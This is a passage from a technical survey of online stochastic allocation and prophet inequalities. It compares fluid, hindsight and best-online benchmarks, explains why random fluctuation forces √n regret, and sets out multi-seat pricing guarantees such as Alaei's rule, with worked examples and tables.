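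The fluid benchmark can be computed from averages alone, and its solution also serves as a plan, which re-solving policies update as capacity runs down. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Re-Solving Heuristic for (Binary) Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, use it because computing the best online value in their problem would require an intractable dynamic program. Their seller has to learn the distributions as she goes. For discrete distributions, when she sees all the relevant outcomes after each decision, they prove regret of order √(n log n) in general, and constant regret when the fluid problem has a unique, nondegenerate solution. At degenerate capacities, the gap between the fluid benchmark and hindsight can itself be of order √n, so even a policy with no regret against hindsight could have regret of that order against the fluid benchmark. These two rates alone therefore don't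 show that the policy makes worse decisions at degenerate capacities.

The fluid benchmark can also distort ratios when capacities are small. Suppose there is one item, and the number of interested buyers has a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The fluid benchmark is 1, but the prophet sells only 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, items on average, because that is the chance that anyone turns up. A seller who serves the first buyer does as well as the prophet but gets only 63% of the fluid benchmark. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Optimal Online Stochastic Matching*, had to avoid this loss to find the exact competitive ratio for matching buyers to many different items, when each match is worth 1 and arrivals are Poisson. They replaced the fluid benchmark with a scheduling problem in which the arrivals become fixed amounts of service and each item becomes a job of random, exponentially distributed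 size. The average optimum of this problem equals the hindsight optimum. With one item and an average of λ buyers, for example, both are 1 − e^(−λ). The resulting competitive ratio is 1 − e/e^e, about 0.8206, and no policy can guarantee more.

The policy behind the 0.8206 ratio does not run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The ratio thus measures the loss from not knowing the future when computing time is unlimited. Comparison with the best online value instead isolates the loss from limited computation, because that benchmark uses only the information the seller has.

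### Competing with a philosopher

For k identical seats and n independent buyers in a known order, the best online value can be computed with a table of about n times k numbers. With m different items, the table needs a row for every set of items that might still be available, which is more than a billion sets for 30 items. This growth raises the question of how much of the best online value a polynomial-time policy can guarantee.

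The research programme started with *Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching* by Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues (2021). In their problem, buyers with random values for the items arrive in a fixed order, and each can receive at most one item. No policy can guarantee more than half of the hindsight optimum, since the problem includes the single-item case. The paper gives a polynomial-time policy that guarantees 0.51 of the best online policy's value. It also proves that approximating this value within some constant factor is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* by Braverman, Derakhshan and colleagues (2024) calls the best online policy a "philosopher", because it has no foresight but unlimited time to think. A philosopher inequality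 is a guarantee relative to that policy's value.

Since the benchmark itself is too hard to compute, the proofs use an upper bound on it. Suppose buyer t shows up with probability p_t and then has known values for the items. Let x_{i,t} be the probability that item i goes to buyer t. Any online policy must satisfy

x_{i,t} ≤ p_t · (1 − Σ_{s<t} x_{i,s}),

because the item must still be free and the buyer must show up, and these two events are independent. A prophet can break this constraint by keeping the item free exactly when a good buyer is coming. In the instance with a sure 1 followed by a 1% chance of 100, the ordinary fluid problem sells to the first buyer with probability 0.99 and to the second with probability 0.01, for a total of 1.99. The added constraint limits the second probability to 0.01(1 − x₁), so the total is at most x₁ + (1 − x₁) = 1. That is exactly the best online value.

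A seller with one item can always carry out the plan given by this linear program, but a seller with several items may not be able to, because each buyer can take only one. When a buyer arrives, each unsold item is offered to him with the probability that the plan requires. If many items are each offered independently with a small probability, and these probabilities add up to 1, the chance that at least one is offered is only about 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. *Max-Weight Online Stochastic Matching* (2022) proved a guarantee of this size for buyers who arrive one by one, and a guarantee of one half for a version in which possible matches arrive one by one. Later work raised the first figure to 0.652.

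Braverman and colleagues reached 0.678 by making the proposals depend on each other. With two free items that should each propose half the time, two separate coin tosses produce no proposal in a quarter of cases and two proposals in another quarter. A single toss to choose between them always produces exactly one proposal. Their method extends this idea to any number of items and any probabilities. They combine it with an adjustment that makes an item less likely to be matched early and more likely later.

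The following guarantees show how far apart the two yardsticks can be.

| Problem | Largest share of the hindsight optimum that any policy can guarantee | Share of the best online value guaranteed in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| One item, fixed order | 1/2 | 1 |
| One item, random order | between 0.7005 and 0.7235 | 1 − ε, for any fixed ε > 0 |
| Different items, one per buyer | 1/2 | 0.678 |
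| Bundles with diminishing returns | 1/2 | slightly above 1/2 |
| Divisible items with concave, diminishing returns | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The result for bundles is from *Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities* (Sun, Tang and Wang, 2025), which also shows a limit of the present method. For a broader class of preferences, known as XOS, the best online value can be as low as half of the linear program's value, so a proof that relies on this program can't give more than one half, even if a better policy exists. The 2/3 figure is from *Philosopher and Prophet Inequalities for Divisible Items* (Oliveira, Singh and Singla, 2026). The seller in that paper compares her remaining supply with the supply the plan predicted for that moment, and cuts each buyer's portion when she is running low. If the items could not be divided, she could only accept or refuse.

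Several of these problems are computationally hard even when they look simple. Teng and Yang (2026), in *Computational Hardness of Online Stochastic Matching*, proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the best online value of matching within some constant factor, even when all buyers come from one distribution, every match is worth 1, and each buyer can use only two of the items. With one item and buyers arriving in random order, a close approximation is possible, but they showed that computing an optimal policy exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial problems.

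The hardness argument for random order uses one buyer with a sure value x and n buyers whose value is 1 with small probabilities a₁, …, a_n and otherwise 0. When the sure value arrives, the seller should take it if the chance of a later 1 is below x. That chance is close to the sum of the a_i over the buyers still to come, who could be any subset of the n. If x increases slightly, the best online value rises at a rate equal to the probability of accepting x. This rate jumps at x = b, and from the size of the jump one can work out how many sets of the a_i add up to b. Counting such sets is a known hard problem, so computing the best online value is hard too, even though the right decision in this instance is easy once x arrives. Adding a second sure value makes the decisions hard to compute as well.

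A philosopher inequality does not replace a prophet inequality. In the matching problem, a guarantee of 0.678 of the best online value implies only 0.339 of the hindsight optimum, because the best online value may be just half of that optimum. Other polynomial-time policies guarantee half of the hindsight optimum. A seller who can estimate the expected value of one policy of each kind by simulation can run the better one and have both guarantees, up to estimation error.

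### When decisions change the future

In the problems so far, accepting a buyer affects the future only by using up capacity. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (Chen, 2026) studies decisions that also change the state in which later requests arrive. For example, a computer cluster slows down under heavy load, and a customer's trust in a retailer depends on how the retailer has treated him before. Without such a state, the hindsight optimum depends only on how many requests of each type arrive, but here it also depends on their order and on random changes in the state.

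If the prophet can foresee those changes too, the benchmark becomes far too high. Suppose a shop has one van, which makes a delivery worth 1 on every day that it starts from the shop. For each delivery, the driver chooses between two roads, and a fair coin toss decides which one is blocked. The van is back by the next morning if the driver chooses the open road, but otherwise it returns a day late and the shop misses a delivery. No policy can do better than guess, so a delivery takes one and a half days on average and the shop makes about 2n/3 deliveries in n days. A prophet always picks the open road and makes n. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least about n/3, which hides smaller differences between good and poor policies. Chen cites earlier work showing that the gap between such a prophet and the best policy can be proportional to n.

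Chen therefore uses a fluid benchmark, the value of the best plan for dividing time among states and actions, subject to limits on average resource use and to the rates at which the state changes. For the van, the share q of days that start at the shop must satisfy q = q/2 + (1 − q), which gives q = 2/3 and a benchmark of 2n/3, in line with the best policy. The drawback is the loss of order √n at degenerate capacities, which Chen accepts as unavoidable with this benchmark. The benchmark can also be far too high, because a plan may divide its time between groups of states that its own actions never connect. Chen gives such an instance in which every policy falls short by at least n/4. The results on small regret therefore assume that the plan can move between all the states it uses.

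### Expected shares and realised shares

Fairness causes a different difficulty. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, consider a budget of 1 that a decision-maker divides among n people who arrive in turn. Person i has a random value X_i per unit of budget, so a share a_i gives a utility of u_i = a_i·X_i. Instead of the total, the objective is

W(u) = ( (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α)),

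where a higher α puts more weight on those who are worst off. At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, the limit at α = 1 is the geometric mean, and as α grows without bound it approaches the smallest utility.

Averaging over chance before or after applying the objective W gives the same result when W is the ordinary average, but not for other objectives. For example, W could be the smaller of two people's utilities. If each person values the whole budget at 1 and a coin toss decides who gets it, both have an expected utility of 1/2, so applying W after averaging gives 1/2. Applying W first gives 0, because one person always receives nothing.

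When W applies to expected utilities, the best competitive ratio is 1/2 for every α, as in the classic setting. Dütting and colleagues prove this by showing that for any list of expected utilities the prophet can achieve, some online policy gives every person at least half as much in expectation. When W applies to realised utilities and α is above 1, the best ratio is exactly 1/n.

An example with two people shows the cause. Suppose the first has value 1 for certain, and the second has value 0.01 with probability 0.99 and value 100 otherwise. The objective is to maximise the average of the smaller of their two utilities. A prophet sees both values and equalises the utilities by giving a larger share of the budget to the person with the lower value, which achieves an average of 0.0197. The decision-maker has to set the first person's share before she knows whether the second will need almost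 all of the budget or almost none of it. Her best possible average is 0.0100, about 51% of the prophet's. Each additional person adds another such commitment, and with n people her result falls to 1/n of the prophet's in the worst case.

An equal split gives each person at least 1/n of what any other division would, so it guarantees 1/n without using any of the values. For realised fairness with α above 1, the worst-case ratio against hindsight therefore cannot distinguish the best policy from one that ignores all the information it receives.

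## Why random fluctuation forces a loss on every policy

In the example with 10,000 buyers whose values were 1 or 0, the seller fell about 20 short of the fluid benchmark without making a bad decision. Random counts can also make her fall short of the hindsight optimum, by an amount of order √n. Some of her decisions then turn out wrong, but no policy could have avoided such mistakes on average.

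### Sure ones, then coin tosses

A seller has k seats. The first k buyers each value a seat at 1. The next k each value a seat at 2 or 0 with equal probability, independently of each other. The seller knows the arrival order and the value distributions in advance. Let N be the number of buyers who value a seat at 2, which is k/2 on average.

The prophet sells to all N buyers with value 2 and gives the other k − N seats to ones, for a total of k + N. The seller has to deal with the ones before she sees any of the later values. If she keeps c seats back, she collects k − c from the ones and then 2 from each of min(N, c) later buyers. Her loss is therefore

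(k + N) − (k − c) − 2 min(N, c) = |N − c|.

If N exceeds c, ones occupy N − c seats that twos could have had, and she loses 1 on each. If N is less than c, then c − N seats that ones could have filled stay empty, and she again loses 1 on each.

The best c is a median of N, which is k/2 when k is even. The expected loss is then the average distance between the number of heads in k coin tosses and k/2:

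E|N − k/2| = (k/2) · C(k, k/2) / 2^k ≈ √(k/2π) ≈ 0.4√k,

where C(k, k/2) is the number of ways to choose k/2 items from k. For k = 100, she loses 3.98 of the prophet's 150. Keeping back 45 or 55 seats instead of 50 raises the loss to about 5.8.

An adaptive policy can't do better. While the seller is choosing c, she sees only ones, which she already knew were coming. Her c is therefore independent of N, even if she randomizes, and no value of c beats the median. Better forecasts of the odds wouldn't help either, since she knows them exactly.

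The fluid plan for this instance accepts k/2 ones and k/2 twos, for a total value of 1.5k. The hindsight optimum is also 1.5k, so an online policy's entire shortfall against either benchmark comes from not knowing the future.

The loss is 2.7% of the prophet's value for k = 100 and 0.27% for k = 10,000. *Automated Online Mechanism Design and Prophet Inequalities* (Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Sandholm, 2007) uses a closely related instance, in which a number of certain 1s proportional to √k is followed by 2k draws that are each 0 or 2 with equal probability. It states, omitting the proof for lack of space, that for large k the prophet can earn at least 1 + √(1/(512k)) times as much as any seller. That is about 1 + 0.044/√k, compared with about 1 + 0.27/√k for the simpler instance. *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack* (2021) shows that for k >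 1 some policy always earns more than 1 − 1/√(k + 3) of the prophet's value, so the share lost need not shrink more slowly than 1/√k.

### What the argument needs

The loss depends on four features of the instance: the seller cannot take back an acceptance, seats are scarce, the uncertain buyers come late, and no buyers come after them to fill an empty seat. The table shows the smallest expected loss for k = 100 when one of these features is missing or weaker.

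| Change to the instance | Smallest expected loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.98 |
| She may cancel an accepted 1 at no cost | 0 |
| She may cancel an accepted 1 for a fee of 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 200 seats instead of 100 | 0 |
| 160 seats | 0.04 |
| All the uncertain buyers come before the ones | 0 |
| Half the uncertain buyers come before the ones | 2.8 |
| Another 20 sure ones come at the end | 0.08 |

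With free cancellation, the seller accepts every 1 and replaces one whenever a 2 arrives. If each cancellation costs 0.1, she holds back about 43 seats and cancels a few 1s in most runs. The resulting loss is much smaller than the original, but it still grows like √k.

Extra seats help by absorbing fluctuations in the number of twos. With 160 seats, she can accept all 100 ones and still serve 60 later buyers, and more than 60 twos arrive less than 2% of the time. The prophet can use only 150 seats on average, so the extra ten are a margin of two standard deviations.

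Reversing the order removes the loss because she can count the twos before she sells the remaining seats to ones. Moving only half of the uncertain buyers forward reduces the loss by just a factor of √2, because the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty is proportional to the square root of the number of late draws.

With the 20 late buyers, the seller can hold back 60 seats and fill up to 20 of them at the end, so she matches the prophet whenever N is between 40 and 60. A few late buyers of moderate value can therefore remove most of the loss, if there are about as many of them as the likely error in her forecast.

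*Online Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Based Non-stationarity* (Jiang, Li and Zhang, 2020) proves a regret bound of order √T over T periods when the decision-maker knows each period's distribution, even if the distributions differ. The instance with ones and coin tosses shows that no policy can improve this order in general. The paper also cites work that bounds regret by a constant when the distributions are known and there are finitely many possible values. This instance has only three possible values, so when distributions change over time, a constant bound needs a further condition, such as a continuing supply of buyers of moderate value.

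When the late uncertainty is larger than √k, the loss is larger too. Hajiaghayi and colleagues consider a seller with k units who does not know how many buyers will come. The number is k or k³ with equal probability, and each buyer has value 1 with probability 1/k and value 1/2 otherwise. If only k buyers come, she should sell to nearly all of them. If k³ come, about k² of them have value 1, and she should sell only to those. Suppose she sells a units at 1/2 among the first k buyers. She then loses about (k − a)/2 if nobody else comes and a/2 if the others do, so her average loss is about k/4 whatever a is. Hajiaghayi and colleagues state that every policy loses at least k/8 − 1 on average, so the share lost does not shrink to zero as k grows.

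### One distribution for all buyers

When all the values come from one distribution, buyers of moderate value keep arriving rather than all coming first, so the seller can usually correct earlier choices. Robert Kleinberg limited these corrections by making the moderate value rare. He sent the example to Arlotto and Gurvich, who proved that every policy incurs regret of order √n on it.

Suppose there are 10,000 buyers and 5,000 seats, and each buyer's value is 3 with probability 0.495, 2 with probability 0.01, and 1 with probability 0.495. On average there are 4,950 threes, 100 twos and 4,950 ones. The seller should accept every 3 while seats last, and she can wait until late to accept most of the ones she takes because they are plentiful. The difficult decision is whether to accept the twos.

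The number of twos the prophet accepts depends on how many threes and ones turn up, and each of these counts has a standard deviation of about 50. If there are at least 5,000 threes, the prophet fills every seat with a three and accepts no twos. If there are at least 5,000 ones, the threes and twos together number at most 5,000, so he accepts all the twos.

Suppose the first half of the sequence was exactly average, with 2,475 threes, 50 twos and 2,475 ones. The threes then reach 5,000 only if the second half contains at least 2,525 of them, 50 more than average. The standard deviation of the number of threes in half the sequence is about 35, so the probability of this is about 0.08. By symmetry, the ones reach 5,000 with the same probability.

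The seller has already answered the 50 buyers with value 2. Say she accepted a of them. If the threes reach 5,000, each accepted 2 occupies a seat that a 3 could have had, so she loses at least a. If the ones reach 5,000, each rejected 2 leaves a seat that only a 1 can fill, so she loses at least 50 − a. The expected loss from these two cases alone is therefore at least about

0.08a + 0.08(50 − a) = 4.

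As in the simpler instance, her choice cancels out. She can't repair the damage with the twos still to come. If the threes reach 5,000, no 2 should have a seat, and rejecting later twos doesn't free the seats already sold. If the ones reach 5,000, the prophet also accepts every later 2, so she only matches him by accepting them and doesn't make up for the twos she rejected earlier.

After other first halves, the probabilities of the two extreme cases are further apart. If 35 more threes than average have arrived, and 35 fewer ones, the chance of reaching 5,000 threes rises to 0.34 and the chance of reaching 5,000 ones falls to 0.008. A seller who had rejected all the twos so far could then expect to lose little by it. Averaged over all first halves, the expected loss is still at least about 1.3, even if we always count whichever way of treating the twos loses less.

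That figure is generous to the seller because it is calculated as if she already had the half-time information when the early twos arrived. She must answer each buyer on the odds at the moment he arrives, when both extreme cases are usually more likely than at half-time. Adding up the smaller expected loss, from accepting or rejecting, for each of the 100 or so twos on those odds gives a regret of at least about 3.8. This is a lower bound because it ignores the runs that end between the two extremes.

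### From the example to a proof

Arlotto and Gurvich's proof avoids any assumption about an average first half. It starts with runs that have few threes, in which the prophet accepts every 2, and in which at least half of the twos arrive in the first half. There are then two possibilities for what the seller has done by half-time:

- She has accepted fewer than a quarter of all the twos in the run. She has then rejected at least a quarter of them, and each rejection costs her the difference between the middle and the lowest value.
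- She has accepted at least a quarter of them. In that case, keep the first half unchanged and turn enough of the ones in the second half into threes to fill every seat with a 3. She has seen the same first half, so she has accepted the same twos, and each now costs her the difference between the highest and the middle value.

The change involves a number of buyers proportional to √n, which is a fixed number of standard deviations, so the altered runs are less likely than the original ones by at most a constant factor, whatever n is. In both cases the seller's loss is proportional to the number of twos, so it is of order √n.

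The constant in this proof is extremely small because the paper sets the capacity too far above the average number of buyers with the highest value. There are n = 1/ε² buyers and k = n/2 seats, for a parameter ε. The highest value, 3, has probability 1/2 − 4ε, the middle value, 2, has probability 2ε, and the lowest has probability 1/2 + 2ε. Setting ε = 0.01 gives 10,000 buyers, with an average of 4,600 threes and 200 twos. The 5,000 seats are eight standard deviations above the average number of threes. Accepting twos does harm only in runs with at least 5,200 threes, which is twelve standard deviations above average and has a probability of about 10⁻³³.

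The theorem is still correct, since it only requires some positive constant. But at these parameters, a seller who accepts every 3 and every 2 and fills the remaining seats with ones will almost never be wrong. For the same n and ε, Arlotto and Gurvich compute that the regret is largest at 4,700 seats, midway between the average number of threes and the average number of threes and twos combined. The version with probabilities 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495 sets the capacity at that midpoint.

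### When only the order is random

The same reasoning applies when the values are fixed in advance and only their order is random. Mahdian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Additively Competitive Secretaries*, study a seller who may choose k of 2k values between 0 and 1 without knowing what they are. For k = 10,000, their proof uses these two inputs:

| Input | Buyers with value 1 | Buyers with value 1/2 | Buyers with value 0 | What the prophet does with the halves |
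|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 20 | 9,980 | Rejects all |
| B | 9,980 | 20 | 10,000 | Accepts all |

A fair coin chooses the input. By the time half the buyers have arrived, the seller has seen 5,000 ones on average under input A and 4,990 under input B, with a standard deviation of about 35 under both. Even her best guess of the input would be wrong about 44% of the time. By then she has already had to answer about ten of the buyers with value 1/2, and each wrong answer reduces her total by 1/2, so she loses about 2.2 on average.

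Mahdian and colleagues prove that every policy loses at least √k/1600 on average over the coin toss, and so at least that much on one of the two inputs. Here that bound is only 0.06. Kleinberg stated a bound of this order in 2005, but Mahdian and colleagues found no explicit proof in his paper and supplied one. Kleinberg's algorithm from the same paper has regret of at most order √k, so the lower bound can be improved by at most a constant factor.

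In the three-value example, the seller knew the distribution but the future was random, whereas this seller faces a sequence whose composition is already fixed but hidden from her by the random order. The loss is of the same order because a sample of half the buyers fluctuates by about √k, so she can't use it to detect a difference of that size in time.

### A different distribution for each n

The √n in Kleinberg's example may seem to contradict Arlotto and Gurvich's constant bound on regret for finitely many values, but the two results choose the distribution and n in opposite orders:

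- For every distribution with finitely many values, there is a constant that bounds the best regret for all n and k.
- For every large n, there is a distribution with three values, and a capacity, for which every policy has regret of at least a fixed multiple of √n.

In Kleinberg's example the distribution changes with n, because the probability of the middle value shrinks like 1/√n. The constant in the first result depends on the smallest probability in the distribution, so it grows as that probability shrinks.

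The version with values 3, 2 and 1 shows how this works. Let p be the probability of a 2, let the other two values be equally likely, and let there be n/2 seats. The capacity is then about h = p√n standard deviations from each of the two extreme cases. If Q and φ are the upper-tail probability and the density of the standard normal distribution, the bound that gave 3.8 becomes approximately

(np/2) · [(1 + h²)Q(h) − hφ(h)].

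| n | Minimum regret if p stays at 0.01 | Minimum regret if p = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 40,000 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 90,000 | 0.1 | 11.3 |

If p stays at 0.01, the number of twos grows in proportion to n, while the random variation in the number of threes grows only like √n. With 90,000 buyers there are about 900 twos, and the capacity is three standard deviations from either extreme. The seller can then start with a rough guess about the twos and correct it as the numbers become clearer, because enough twos are still to come. The figure of 0.1 means only that this particular argument no longer proves she must take a loss, not that her regret tends to zero.

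If p falls like 1/√n, she never gains this room for correction, because the number of twos stays close to the likely error in her forecast of the number of threes. The bound then grows in proportion to √n.

For any fixed p, the bound is largest when n is close to 1/p², where it is about 0.038/p. A value with a probability of one in a thousand can therefore force a regret of about 38 when there are a million buyers. Since 0.038/p grows without limit as p shrinks, no single constant can bound the regret for all distributions, even those with only three values.

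Many papers on online allocation define regret so that the distribution can vary with the horizon. *The Best of Many Worlds* (2020), for example, fixes the number of periods T and takes the worst case over all distributions of requests. Under this definition, regret of order √T is the best possible. *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (2020) cites Arlotto and Gurvich for an example by Kleinberg, which shows that even policies that know the distribution can't do better. That paper's policy achieves the same order without knowing the distribution.

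A real seller has one distribution and one n, so neither limit describes her situation exactly. In the three-value problem, she can compare np, the expected number of buyers with the middle value, to √n. If the two are similar and capacity lies near the midpoint, she should expect a loss that no policy can remove. If np is many times larger than √n, she can avoid most of the loss by responding to the seats and buyers that remain.

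## Choosing several items: guarantees that approach one

When k certain values of 1 come before k values decided by coin tosses, the share of the hindsight optimum that the seller must lose shrinks like 1/√k. The worst-case guarantee for k identical seats approaches one at the same rate, even if every buyer's value has a different distribution. How close the seller gets to that rate depends on whether she accounts for the number of unsold seats.

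### One price for k seats

Hajiaghayi and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind. Their seller offers every buyer the same price, set so that on average about k − √(2k ln k) buyers are willing to pay it. With 100 seats, that is about 70 buyers. Demand then rarely exceeds 100, so almost every willing buyer gets a seat. Because some seats stay empty, the seller loses a fraction of order √(ln k / k) of the prophet's value.

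A less cautious price does better, and the revenue-and-surplus argument for one seat shows by how much. Let N be the number of buyers whose values reach the price τ, and let S again be the sum of E[(V_i − τ)⁺] over all buyers. Expected revenue is τ·E[min(N, k)]. Each buyer finds a free seat with probability at least P(N < k), so expected surplus is at least P(N < k)·S. The prophet expects at most kτ + S. The seller's share of his value is therefore at least the smaller of

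E[min(N, k)]/k and P(N < k).

Raising the price lowers the first number and raises the second. With one seat, the best compromise is the median rule. With 100 seats, it is a price that, on average, about 88 buyers are willing to pay, and both numbers are then about 0.88 in the worst case.

No fixed price can guarantee more than that. Suppose 10,000 buyers have values very close to 1, and one last buyer has value 400,000 with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise 0. The prophet expects about 140: 100 from the earlier buyers and 40 from the last one. A seller with a fixed price can't control how many buyers will pay it, so to have a good chance of keeping a seat for the last buyer, she must set a price at which she expects to sell well below 100 seats. Her best price loses about 17 of the 140. A seller who tracks how many seats are left can sell 99, keep one for the last buyer, and lose only 1.

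The logarithm comes from the same trade-off. As k grows, the fixed price must be set high enough to make selling out less and less likely, so expected demand must fall below k by a growing number of standard deviations. Alaei (2011) notes in *Bayesian Combinatorial Auctions* that non-adaptive strategies cannot avoid the extra factor of √(ln k) in the closely related problem underlying his method.

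### Alaei's rule

Alaei's seller also uses a single price, but she sometimes refuses to sell if she has already sold too many seats. The rule has three steps.

1. Find the fluid plan. This is the price τ that exactly k buyers exceed on average. If the seller could serve all of them in every run, she would earn the fluid benchmark D, which is at least the hindsight optimum H.
2. Scale the plan down. Choose a number γ below 1, and aim to offer each buyer a seat at price τ with probability exactly γ. The offer depends only on earlier buyers and the seller's own coin tosses, so it is independent of the buyer's value. She therefore earns γ times his contribution to the plan, and γD in total.
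3. Make the offers when stock is plentiful. Before each buyer arrives, she can compute how likely each number of past sales is. She makes the offer in the fraction γ of possible runs with the fewest sales. In practice this means a cutoff: below it she always makes the offer, above it she never does, and exactly at it she tosses a biased coin.

With two seats and four buyers whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the price is 1/2 and the fluid benchmark is 1.5. The largest γ that works is 14/19, and the rule is as follows.

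| Buyer | Chance of an offer if no seat has gone | If one seat has gone | Probability that both have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14/19 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/19 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5/19 |

Averaged over past sales, each buyer has a 14/19 chance of an offer. The early refusals keep the last buyer's chance as high as everyone else's. The seller earns 14/19 × 1.5, or about 1.105, which is 79% of the prophet's 1.4.

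The remaining step is to show that the rule never tries to sell a seat when none is left. Alaei pictures the probabilities as one unit of sand on a line, where the amount of sand at position j is the probability that j seats have been sold. All the sand starts at 0. When a buyer arrives whose value exceeds the price with probability x, the seller selects the leftmost γ of the sand, and a fraction x of it moves one step to the right.

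Two facts limit how far the sand can spread. Its average position is γ times the sum of the x's so far, which is at most γk. It also stays bunched near its front, because the rule always moves the sand at the back. Specifically, Alaei proves that the amount of sand up to any position behind the front is less than γ times the amount up to the next position. The sand's average distance to a barrier one step beyond the current cutoff is therefore less than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ).

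If the rule ever needed an extra seat, the barrier would be at k + 1, which would require

k + 1 < γk + 1/(1 − γ).

For k = 100 and γ = 0.90, the right-hand side is 90 + 10 = 100, so this cannot happen. For γ = 0.91, it is about 102, and the argument no longer rules it out. Alaei's simple formula, γ = 1 − 1/√(k + 3), gives a safe value of γ for every k. At k = 100, that value is 0.901.

The rule does not require the seller to know the order in which buyers arrive. She needs the distributions to set the price, but she can then use each buyer's probability when he arrives.

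### The best possible version

In *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack*, Jiang, Ma and Zhang determined the largest γ that works on every instance. They wrote the problem of giving everyone an equal chance as a linear program and proved that Alaei's way of choosing runs is optimal, whatever probabilities are still to come, but that his value of γ was too low. The worst case is a very large number of buyers who each exceed the price with a tiny probability.

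The table compares three guarantees. For k up to 8, the fixed-price figures are those that Jiang, Ma and Zhang list as the previous best. The ones for k above 1 come from 2020 work by Chawla and coauthors. The last two entries in the right-hand column are extrapolated from the curve 1 − 0.65/√k + 0.15/k, which fits all the published values for k from 1 to 8 to within 0.001.

| k | One fixed price | Alaei's formula | Alaei's rule with the best γ |
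|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.553 | 0.615 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.622 | 0.712 |
| 8 | 0.724 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.901 | about 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.980 | 0.990 | about 0.993 |

For small k, a fixed price has a better guarantee than Alaei's formula. Its guarantee becomes the weaker one only at larger k, because its loss includes a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 seats, a fixed price may lose twice as much as Alaei's formula allows.

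The right-hand column is the best possible guarantee against the fluid benchmark. The best guarantee against the prophet may be slightly higher. For k = 2, Jiang, Ma and Zhang constructed an instance on which no policy earns more than 0.6269 of the prophet's value, so their guarantee of 0.6148 can be improved by at most 0.0121. For k = 100, the instance with sure ones and coin tosses limits every policy to about 0.973, so the best guarantee for 100 seats is between 0.901, which Alaei proved, and about 0.973.

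If all values lie between 0 and 1, these shares amount to losses of order √k. The prophet earns at most k, so a seller who follows Alaei's formula loses at most k/√(k + 3), which is less than √k. If we halve the values in the coin-toss instance to fit this range, every policy loses about 0.2√k. With 100 seats, the worst-case regret of the best policy is therefore between about 2 and 9.9. If the values have no upper limit, the guaranteed share still holds, but the absolute loss can be arbitrarily large.

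### When no buyer is always last

The fixed price did badly because the most valuable buyer came last, when the seats were most likely to be sold out. If all the values come from one distribution, the most valuable buyer is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, and the logarithm disappears.

This case has an exact solution. Let the seller set the price that k of the n buyers exceed on average, and let v̄ be the mean of the values above that price. The fluid benchmark is then k·v̄. The seller earns v̄ for each seat she sells, or E[min(Y, k)]·v̄ on average, where Y is the number of buyers above the price. Her share of the fluid benchmark is E[min(Y, k)]/k for every distribution. When n is large, this is

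1 − e^(−k)k^k/k! ≈ 1 − 1/√(2πk),

or 0.960 for k = 100. Cruz-Ossa, Perez-Salazar and Verdugo (2026), in *Competition Versus Complexity in Multiple-Selection Prophet Inequalities*, prove that no other choice of a single price gives a better worst-case share of the prophet's value. The hardest distributions for it resemble a sure value combined with a very small chance of an enormous one, for which the hindsight optimum almost equals the fluid benchmark.

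Arnosti and Ma proved in 2021 that a suitable fixed price has the same guarantee when the distributions differ but the buyers arrive in random order. In the example with the prize worth 40 on average, random order reduces the loss under the best fixed price from about 17 to less than 5. The buyer with the prize is now as likely to arrive early as late, so the seller can set a price low enough that, on average, slightly more than 100 buyers would pay it.

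Changing the threshold over time still helps when the distributions are identical. For k = 5, a single threshold guarantees 0.825 of the hindsight optimum, while the best known upper bound for policies that can change their thresholds is 0.909.

### How many extra buyers replace foresight

The seller could look for more buyers instead of refining her policy. Cruz-Ossa and colleagues ask how many she needs if she keeps a single price and all values come from one distribution. She sees m buyers, while the prophet still chooses from only n. The same price as before is optimal in the worst case for every m, and the formula for her share stays the same except that Y now counts the buyers with values above the price among m rather than n.

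With one seat, she fails to sell with probability about e^(−m/n), so she needs ln(1/ε) times as many buyers as the prophet to match a share 1 − ε of the prophet's value. She needs about 37% more buyers to reach a share of 0.745, the best any policy can guarantee without extra buyers, and about 4.6 times as many to reach 0.99. Cruz-Ossa and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for any fixed number of extra buyers, some distribution leaves even the best online policy short of the prophet's full value.

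With many seats, a small surplus of buyers can do much more. Cruz-Ossa and colleagues emphasise that with 1% more buyers, the share lost falls exponentially in k instead of like 1/√k. The formula shows how large k must be before this matters:

| Seats | Share lost with no extra buyers | With 1% more | With 10% more | With 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.4% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
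| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.08% | negligible | negligible |

The extra buyers help once the demand they add exceeds the shortfall due to chance. With 100 seats, 1% more buyers adds one willing buyer on average, while the standard deviation is ten. With 10,000 seats, it adds 100, which is one standard deviation. A seller of 100 seats would need 10% more buyers to add one standard deviation of demand.

Cruz-Ossa and colleagues conclude that a larger pool of buyers can help a seller more than an optimal pricing policy. That conclusion depends on letting the prophet choose only from the original n buyers. If the prophet could choose from all m, a fixed price would again lose about 1/√(2πk) of the prophet's value in the worst case, so the extra buyers raise the seller's earnings but don't make up for her lack of foresight about them.

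### When more capacity stops helping

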